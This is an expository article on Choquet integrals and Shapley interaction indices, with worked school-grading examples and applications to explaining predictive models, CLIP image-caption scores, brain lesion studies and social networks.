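Suppose a school grades its students in several subjects and wants one overall grade. The subjects are the players. The worth v(S) of a set S of subjects is the overall grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a student should get for the best possible score in every subject in S and the worst possible score in the rest. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, set up the problem this way and obtain the grades of all other students by interpolating between these extreme cases.

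A game of this kind is a capacity, or fuzzy measure, if the empty set has worth 0, all the criteria together have worth 1, and adding a criterion never lowers the worth of a set. The last condition means a better score in one subject can't lower the overall grade. The Shapley values of a capacity add up to 1, so they work as shares of importance. The pair index lies between −1 and 1. With two criteria, it is 1 if a top score in one is useless without a top score in the other, −1 if a top score in either is enough, and 0 if their separate worths add up to 1.

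### The Choquet integral

A weighted mean has one weight for each criterion. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, uses the weight of every set of criteria that matters for the scores at hand. To turn a student's scores into a grade:

1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Start with the lowest score, which the student has reached in every subject. It counts in full, because all the subjects together have weight 1.
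3. For each step up to the next score, multiply the size of the step by the weight of the set of subjects in which the student has reached that next score.
4. Add everything up.

If each set's weight is the sum of its members' weights, the result is a weighted mean. For any capacity, the result lies between the lowest and highest scores, and suitable capacities give the minimum, maximum or median. The result is also the Lovász extension from the earlier section on dividends, evaluated at the scores.

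According to Grabisch, the first application was Tanaka and Sugeno's 1988 study of printed color images. They grouped 15 criteria, such as contrast and transparency, into three factors before combining them.

### Three students

Grabisch illustrates the method with a school that values science more than literature and gives mathematics, physics and literature the weights 3, 3 and 2. Scores run from 0 to 20.

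| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted mean | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.63 | 14.9 |

The weighted mean ranks A first, although A is weak in literature and C has no weak subject. Grabisch attributes this to the overlap between mathematics and physics. Students who are good at one are usually good at the other, so the mean counts the same ability twice. A capacity can correct this by keeping the ratio 3 : 3 : 2 for single subjects, giving the two sciences together little more weight than either alone, and giving literature with a science more than the sum of their separate weights.

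| Set of subjects | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 |
| Physics | 0.45 |
| Literature | 0.3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.5 |
| Literature and either science | 0.9 |
| All three | 1 |

Student A has at least 10 in everything, at least 16 in both sciences and 18 in mathematics alone, so the Choquet integral is

10 × 1 + (16 − 10) × 0.5 + (18 − 16) × 0.45 = 13.9.

For B the sum is 10 + 2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 = 13.6, and for C it is 14 + 1 × 0.9 = 14.9, so C now comes first.

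The pair indices match the school's intentions. The second difference of mathematics and physics is 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.4 without literature and 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.5 with it, so the index is −0.45. For literature and either science, the second differences are 0.15 and 0.05, and the index is 0.10. These indices describe how the school combines scores, and they would be the same if its students' results in mathematics and physics were unrelated.

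The Shapley values are about 0.29 for each science and 0.42 for literature. Literature is now the most important subject on average, although the school wanted the opposite and gave it the smallest weight on its own. Much of the new ranking comes from this shift. If we use the Shapley values as plain weights, we already get the new order, with 14.71 for C, 14.08 for A and 13.92 for B. When the two sciences have equal weights, a weighted mean puts C above A exactly when literature counts for more than each science.

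The example therefore doesn't show that the school needs a Choquet integral to put C first. But the integral can do something a weighted mean can't when the school compares two students with the same score in mathematics, one better at physics and the other better at literature.

| Mathematics | Physics 16, literature 10 | Physics 10, literature 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 13.9 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

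When two students have the same mathematics score, the one with the better literature score ranks higher if both are strong in mathematics, and the one with the better physics score ranks higher if both are weak in it. A weighted mean cannot reverse the order in this way, because the shared mathematics score adds the same amount to both grades.

### When only pairs have dividends

Because it is the Lovász extension, the Choquet integral is the sum of all the dividends, each multiplied by the lowest score in its group. If no group larger than a pair has a dividend, only single criteria and pairs remain:

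C = Σ v(i) × x_i + Σ over pairs of I_ij × min(x_i, x_j),

where x_i is the score on criterion i. In such a capacity v(i) is φ_i minus half the sum of i's pair indices. The smaller of two scores is their average minus half the gap between them. Putting both facts into the formula gives

C = Σ φ_i × x_i − 1/2 × Σ over pairs of I_ij × |x_i − x_j|.

The overall grade is the mean of the scores on the criteria, weighted by their Shapley values, plus a correction for the gap between the scores on each pair of criteria. If the pair's interaction index is positive, that gap lowers the grade, and if the index is negative, it raises the grade.

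Grabisch and Roubens, in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, write the same formula in three parts:

C = Σ over positive pairs of I_ij × min(x_i, x_j) + Σ over negative pairs of |I_ij| × max(x_i, x_j) + Σ [φ_i − 1/2 × Σ over j of |I_ij|] × x_i.

A positive index gives weight to the smaller of the two scores, so raising only the larger one doesn't increase the pair's term. A negative index gives weight to the larger score, so one good score is enough to make the term large. The rest of each criterion's importance is the weight on its own score.

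Not every choice of values and indices gives a capacity, since the worth of a set must never fall when a criterion joins it. In a game with no dividends above pairs, criterion i adds v(i) to a set T, plus its pair index with each member of T. In terms of the Shapley value, this marginal contribution is

φ_i + 1/2 × (sum of I_ij over j in T) − 1/2 × (sum of I_ij over j outside T).

The smallest value occurs when T contains exactly the criteria whose index with i is negative. Every index then counts against i, and the contribution is φ_i minus half the sum of the absolute values of i's pair indices. So the game is monotone if and only if, for every criterion,

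φ_i ≥ 1/2 × Σ over j of |I_ij|.

Under this condition, a criterion of little importance can't interact strongly with any other. The condition also makes every coefficient in the three-part formula nonnegative. Since the coefficients add up to 1, the Choquet integral is then a weighted mean of single scores and pairwise minimums and maximums.

The school's capacity narrowly meets the condition. Each science has a Shapley value of 0.292, and half the sum of the absolute values of its interaction indices is 0.275. The three subjects together have a dividend of −0.1, so the pairwise formula is not exact. It gives 13.83, 13.67 and 14.88 instead of 13.9, 13.6 and 14.9. The ranking stays the same, and no grade changes by more than 0.07.

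Sorting problems give one measure of how much an analyst loses by ignoring the dividends of sets larger than pairs. In these problems, each candidate is accepted or rejected, and the rule lists the sets of criteria that suffice for acceptance. A capacity represents the rule if some threshold separates the sufficient sets from the others. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) counts the rules for up to six criteria. The share that plain weights can represent falls quickly as criteria are added, while capacities with no dividends above pairs can represent more than 91%.

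With four criteria, 18 rules need interactions between pairs. One such rule accepts candidates who are good on criteria 1 and 2, or on criteria 3 and 4, and rejects those who are good only on 1 and 3 or only on 2 and 4. Weights on single criteria cannot represent this rule, because each accepted set would have to reach the threshold and each rejected set would have to miss it, yet the two accepted sets have the same total weight as the two rejected sets. A capacity that gives a dividend of 1/2 to each of the two accepted pairs, and zero to every other set, represents the rule.

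### Vetoes

A criterion is a veto if the overall grade can never exceed the score on it. For the Choquet integral, criterion i is a veto exactly when every set without i is worth 0. Any other criterion j then has a Shapley value of 0 when i is absent, so I_ij equals j's Shapley value when i is present and cannot be negative. Grabisch and Roubens also describe the opposite case, a favor, where the overall grade can never fall below the score on i. Every set with i is then worth 1, so the other criteria add nothing once i is present, and I_ij is 0 or negative.

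A criterion can have positive interaction indices with every other criterion without being a veto. In the school example, literature has positive indices with both sciences, but a student with full marks in the sciences and zero in literature still gets half marks overall.

### Criteria with several levels

The ordinary Choquet integral extends judgments about the best and worst scores to all the scores in between. People sometimes treat a middling score as a separate threshold. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interaction indices for multichoice games*, give an engineering example with two criteria, a system's latency and its quality, each at level 0 (not met), 1 (medium) or 2 (fully met). The table shows the overall satisfaction.

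| | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latency 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latency 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The engineer is strict at the low levels, taking the smaller of the two scores, and lenient at the high levels, taking the larger. No ordinary Choquet integral fits this table, even if we are free to choose what a medium score counts for. A full score on latency alone is worth 1, so latency has some weight of its own. A medium score on latency alone is worth 0, so a medium latency score would have to count for nothing. The same holds for quality, so two medium scores would be worth 0 instead of the 1 in the table.

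The right model is a multichoice game, in which each player has a level from 0 to k. If the worth never falls as levels rise and the top profile is worth 1, the game is a k-ary capacity. (The engineer's table must be divided by 2 to meet the second condition.) A related model from decision theory, generalized additive independence (GAI), adds up terms that each depend on a few criteria, so it can represent the preferences of a diner whose choice of wine depends on the dish. In *A comparison of the GAI model and the Choquet integral*, Labreuche and Grabisch (2016) found that, for criteria with finitely many levels, the GAI model coincides with the Choquet integral for k-ary capacities. In *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria*, Grabisch and Labreuche showed that if each GAI term involves at most two criteria and the whole model is monotone, the terms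 can always be chosen so that each is monotone too.

With three levels, a pair of criteria has four second differences, one for each small square in the table. In the engineer's table they are 1 at the low levels, −1 at the high levels and 0 in the two mixed squares. Ridaoui and colleagues define a signed interaction index that counts all steps between levels equally. For two criteria, the middle levels cancel and only the corners remain, which gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. An engineer whose preferences depend heavily on combinations therefore gets the same index as one who adds two scores. To separate these cases, they also propose an absolute interaction index, which adds up the sizes of the local effects and ignores their signs. This index distinguishes the two engineers but does not show whether two criteria complement or replace each other. In their earlier work on three-level scales, Grabisch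 and Labreuche avoided this choice by keeping a separate index for each square.

There is a further limit when a decision has three criteria. Fried (2026), in *What Multichoice Values Cannot See*, considers three consultants, A, B and C, who are each out, part-time or full-time. One game on these levels is 0 unless all three differ. It is 1 if A is out, B is part-time and C is full-time, or if those levels are rotated among the consultants, and −1 for the other three arrangements. Fried proved that every linear value that treats players symmetrically is 0 in this game, so adding it to another game changes none of these values.

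The signed pair index can't detect this game either, because it is 0 for every pair. Swapping two consultants reverses every sign in the game, but a pair's index doesn't depend on the order of its members, so the index must equal its own negative. Recording how any two consultants' levels combine, separately for each combination of levels, would be enough to recover the game.

### Learning the weights from data

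Few people can state the weight of every set of criteria, so analysts usually estimate a capacity from examples. The simplest method uses scored cases, each with an overall grade, and finds the capacity that minimizes the total squared error between the Choquet integrals and the grades. With ten criteria, there are 1,022 unknown weights. Grabisch and Roubens report that with too few examples, many weights come out close to 0 or 1 without justification. A heuristic alternative by Grabisch starts from the plain average of the scores and changes only the weights relevant to the examples.

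The number of examples needed to determine the weights depends on which examples are given. Suppose that a student with 20 in mathematics and 0 in everything else gets a grade of 20, and that a student with 0 in mathematics and 20 in everything else gets 0. Because a capacity is monotone, these two examples determine every weight, however many subjects there are. Any set that includes mathematics has weight 1, and any set without it has weight 0.

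Restricting dividends to pairs makes larger problems manageable. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) learned pairwise Choquet integrals inside an image classifier. Their criteria are concepts such as hair, muzzle and tail. An existing model, which compares images with text, scores each picture on each concept. Eight Choquet integrals combine these scores, and a second layer of integrals turns the eight results into a score for each class. Training adjusts the coefficients of the single scores and of the pairwise minimums and maximums. These coefficients can't be negative and must add up to 1, so monotonicity holds automatically. The pair index of two concepts is the coefficient of their minimum minus that of their maximum.

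The classifier was tested on four datasets with between 15 and 226 concepts. It was the most accurate of the methods compared on two of them, architectural styles and types of location, and came second on the other two. On the hardest dataset, which has 200 species of bird, it reached 34.2% accuracy against 35.8% for the best competitor, but its accuracy varied much less between runs, with a spread of 1.6 points against 12.3. These rankings compare whole classifiers, so they don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the pair terms.

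Each concept there has a single continuous score. Models for criteria with several levels are harder to learn because they have more unknowns. *Learning Preference Models* (Herin, 2025) develops methods for both kinds, including GAI models, that keep only a few interaction terms. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) covers a broad class of models that can transform the score on each criterion and multiply criteria together. In a model of how people judge scientific papers, for example, a paper's contribution can count only if its score is above 2, and a higher soundness score can increase the contribution's value. A weighted mean can express neither effect.

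## Use on predictive models, brains and social networks

For a predictive model, a brain or a social network, the worth of each coalition comes from a calculation or an experiment, rather than from people's judgments as in decisions with several criteria. The analyst still has to decide what it means for a player to be absent, and that decision can reverse the sign of the pair index.

### Turning a prediction into a game

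Suppose a model uses age, blood pressure and other measurements to predict a patient's risk of death. To explain the prediction for one patient, an analyst treats each feature as a player. The worth of a set of features is the model's expected prediction given only the patient's values for those features, minus its average prediction. All the features together are therefore worth the patient's prediction minus the average. Subtracting the average gives the empty set a worth of 0 and does not affect the pair index.

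Each patient has a separate game, so the same two features can have a positive index for one patient and a negative index for another. This happens, for example, when the two features are independent, each is "yes" for half of all patients and "no" for the rest, and the model outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise.

| Answers in the case | Expected output given nothing | Given the first answer | Given the second answer | Given both | Pair index |
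|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| No, no | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the last row, each "no" lowers the expected output by 1/4, and the two together also lower it by 1/4, so one of them is redundant. The index is still positive, because −1/4 is greater than −1/2, the sum of the separate effects. In the glove game, no player lowers a coalition's worth, so a positive index means that two players help each other. Features often lower a prediction, and then a positive index can mean that they duplicate each other.

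### Filling in the missing features

Most models need a value for every feature, so the analyst has to supply the missing ones. Sarpong and Commey describe three standard ways to do it:

- **Single reference:** take the missing values from one fixed case, such as the average person or, for a picture, a blurred copy.
- **Marginal:** take the missing values from each of many background cases in turn, and average the outputs.
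- **Conditional:** average the outputs over the cases that match the known features.

Suppose the two features are whether a person smokes and whether the person has tar in the lungs. In the data, half of the people have both and the other half have neither. The model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, and the case to explain is a smoker with tar in the lungs.

| Known features | Single reference (a non-smoker without tar) | Marginal | Conditional |
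|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Smoking | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tar | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair index | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The same model and person give three different indices. The conditional index is negative because either feature reveals the other, so learning both tells you nothing more than learning one.

Two other models give the same prediction as this one for everyone in the data. In one, only smoking counts, and in the other, either feature is enough.

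| Model | Single reference | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only smoking counts | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Either feature is enough | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The single-reference and marginal indices distinguish the models, but only by running them on smokers without tar and non-smokers with tar, who never occur in the data. The conditional index is −1/2 even for the model that ignores tar. It measures how much the two features' information about the output overlaps, and this overlap depends on the data as well as the model. An analyst studying how a model combines its inputs therefore needs one of the other two indices. None of the three can show whether smoking and tar act together to cause disease.

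The marginal and conditional methods agree in general only if the features are independent. In the model that needs both features, let c be the share of people who have both, with each feature still present in half of them. The marginal index is c and the conditional index is 1 − 3c. The two indices are equal only when c is 1/4, which is the share if the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey call the definition of the worths often the most consequential choice in explanations of this kind and want every published explanation to state it.

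### Blood pressure and age

In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues gave one of the early demonstrations of pair indices on a predictive model. They used data from NHANES I, a US health survey that examined 23,808 people between 1971 and 1974, and a follow-up study that recorded who had died by 1992. They selected 9,932 people with basic blood tests, described each by 14 features, and trained 7,000 decision trees with a maximum depth of 3 to predict the risk of death on a logarithmic scale.

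Lundberg and colleagues plotted each person's Shapley value for systolic blood pressure against the person's reading. People with the same reading had quite different Shapley values, mostly because a high reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people. The researchers then used the halved pair indices described earlier to separate the main effect of blood pressure from its interaction with age. The main effects lay close to a single curve, and the age interaction accounted for most of the remaining variation. They suggested that high blood pressure is less surprising in older people, and that it may take years to become fatal.

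A year later, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 14,407 people, 79 features and 4,785 recorded deaths. The model had 6,765 trees with a maximum depth of 4 and predicted deaths more accurately than a linear model or a neural network. The pattern for blood pressure was the same. For example, a reading of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts at different ages.

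The larger study also found an interaction between age and sex. Being male raised the predicted risk at every age, which made changes in the size of the effect hard to see. The interaction values showed that the gap between men and women was widest at 60. A plausible reason, according to the paper, is deaths from heart disease among men. In a separate model of 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk of kidney failure more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product, was also high.

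These findings are about the models. Young people with high blood pressure may differ from other young people in ways that the survey didn't record, and the difference would then appear in the trees as an effect of blood pressure and age.

How the trees handle missing features also matters, because blood pressure tends to rise with age. Lundberg and colleagues define the worths by the conditional method, but their tree algorithm only approximates it. In the smoking example, a tree that splits only on smoking fits the data perfectly. The conditional index is −1/2, but the algorithm gives 0 because tar never appears in the tree and so cannot change any worth.

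The choice among interaction indices mattered less. In the 2018 model, each path from the root of a tree to a leaf tests at most three features, so no group of more than three features has a nonzero dividend. Halved pair indices and Faith-Shap are therefore identical, but the Shapley–Taylor index can still differ.

### Setting features instead of observing them

The conditional method treats a known feature as something observed, while a causal reading treats it as set by an intervention, which also affects the variables that depend on it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, from February 2026, defines the worth of a set of features as the expected outcome when all of them are set to their values in the case being explained. This requires an equation for each variable and a causal graph showing which variables affect which. The worths describe the outcome in this causal model, not the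 output of a separate predictor.

Suppose again that smoking and tar always occur together, in half of all people, and that exactly those people get a disease. Several causal models fit these facts.

| Causal model | Disease rate, nothing set | Smoking set to yes | Tar set to yes | Both set to yes | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes tar, and tar alone causes the disease | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 |
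| Smoking causes tar, and the disease needs both | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both, and the disease needs both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The data are the same in each row, so the indices differ only because of the causal assumptions. In the first row, smoking acts only through tar, so setting either one is enough and the two are substitutes. The last row matches the marginal method because setting one feature has no effect on the other.

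The graph can also reduce the number of evaluations. In the first row, setting smoking as well as tar has no further effect, because smoking affects the disease only through tar. The paper groups the sets of features that must have the same worth for this reason. Each group contributes its shared worth times a weight of the same form as in the leaf formula for decision trees, so one evaluation per group is enough to compute every pair index exactly. The number of groups can range from the number of features to 2ⁿ, and in 156 real datasets it was often well below 2ⁿ.

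If the data and the graph determine the effect of intervening to set each feature on its own, they also determine the effect of setting any combination, so an analyst has to check n conditions instead of 2ⁿ.

The paper tests these methods mainly on single-feature values. It also includes drawings of the interactions in four datasets (housing, laptop prices, exchange rates and yeast proteins), where the width of the line between two features shows how strongly they interact. It reports no numerical findings about the interactions.

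The causal graphs are also doubtful, because an algorithm learned them from the data. In the housing example, the outcome is floor area, and the method keeps only variables that affect it directly or indirectly. These include the rent, the property tax and the fire insurance premium. Read literally, the graph implies that raising the rent could change the size of the home. Indices that are exact for that graph may still be wrong for real housing. The paper leaves the effect of errors in the graph to future work.

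### Parts of a picture and words of a caption

Some models score how well a caption matches a picture. To explain a score, an analyst can treat patches of the picture and pieces of the caption as players. The worth of a set of players is the score when the model receives only those parts. Pairs matter because a single value for the word "dog" cannot show which part of the picture the word matches.

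Suppose two patches each show the dog, and the score is 1 if the word "dog" and at least one of the patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. This is the glove game, with the patches as the left gloves and the word as the right glove. The word has an index of 1/2 with each patch, and the patches have an index of −1/2 with each other.

Thies and colleagues' May 2026 benchmark included games whose players are caption words and image patches. The games, with about 60 to 72 players each, explained the scores that two versions of CLIP, a widely used image–text model, gave to 200 pictures with captions. The benchmark used a Banzhaf version of the best-fit approach, in which the pair terms are the Banzhaf interaction indices. With this many players, nearly all of the weight goes to coalitions containing between one third and two thirds of the other players. The indices therefore describe how a word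 and a patch interact when about half of the input is hidden.

Nobody can compute the true indices of a game this large, so Thies and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly. They added the parts in order of estimated importance, then removed them in the same order, and measured how quickly the score rose and fell. With 1,000 to 100,000 runs of CLIP per explanation, their tree-based estimator, ProxySHAP, outperformed ProxySPEX and the linear regression used in earlier work on this problem. The optional correction for errors in the trees slowed the calculation about tenfold and did not improve the explanations.

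Another test, on 30 pictures, used the estimated terms to predict the scores of 1,000 random coalitions. ProxySHAP's advantage over the regression was largest with few runs. CLIP processes the picture and the caption separately, so analysts can sample the two separately and combine every picture sample with every caption sample. With this method, 1,000 runs of the version of CLIP with larger patches produced about 279,000 worths.

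These tests measure the explanation as a whole, so an explanation can rank the parts well and still have errors in individual pairs. The experiment compares estimators and does not examine which kinds of words and image regions tend to interact in CLIP.

### Lesions in brains and networks

Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by disabling it and measuring how performance changes. This method fails when two regions can do the same job. Suppose a task needs region 3 and at least one of regions 1 and 2, as in the glove game. Disabling either region 1 or region 2 alone has no effect, so single-lesion experiments would suggest that neither matters. But each has a Shapley value of 1/6, and their pair index of −1/2 shows that they are substitutes.

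Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which uses experiments that disable several elements of a network at once. The players are the elements, and the worth of a set is how well the system performs when the other elements are disabled. The method measures interactions as well as individual contributions, and the paper cites Grabisch and Roubens. Keinan and colleagues applied the method to a model of a neural system and to data from experiments that temporarily switched parts off. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, considered genes as well as neurons.

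Missing worths are a bigger problem with brains than with predictive models, because each one requires an experiment. A second difference needs four worths: with both elements working, with each one disabled alone, and with both disabled. Permanent lesions prevent a single animal from supplying all four, but temporary deactivation makes this possible. Researchers again have to choose what absence means, because other regions may take over the work of a damaged one, and performance can then depend on how long after the damage they measure it.

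### Similar nodes in social networks

In a social network, the players can be people and the worth of a group can be a measure of how central the group is. The pair index then measures how similar two people's positions are.

One simple measure counts the people a group reaches, meaning its members and everyone with a direct link to a member. Each person w adds 1 to this count as soon as w or any of w's contacts joins the group. If w has d links, this is a game of d + 1 players in which any one is enough, and the pair index of any two of them is −1/d. Adding up these games gives the pair index of two people who are not linked to each other:

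I_ij = −(the sum of 1/d over all the contacts that i and j share).

The index becomes more negative as two people share more contacts, because they reach the same people. A shared contact with few links affects the index more than one with hundreds. Without the minus sign, the sum is the resource allocation index, a standard measure for predicting which links are missing from a network or will form next. Computing it requires only the contacts of the two people, not the worth of every coalition.

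In *The Game-Theoretic Interaction Index on Social Networks*, Szczepański, Barcz and colleagues (2015) used Grabisch and Roubens's index to define a measure of similarity between nodes, and showed that it can be computed in polynomial time for their network game. They tested the measure on real networks by predicting links and dividing the networks into communities. They found that it outperformed other local measures of similarity on most of the networks.
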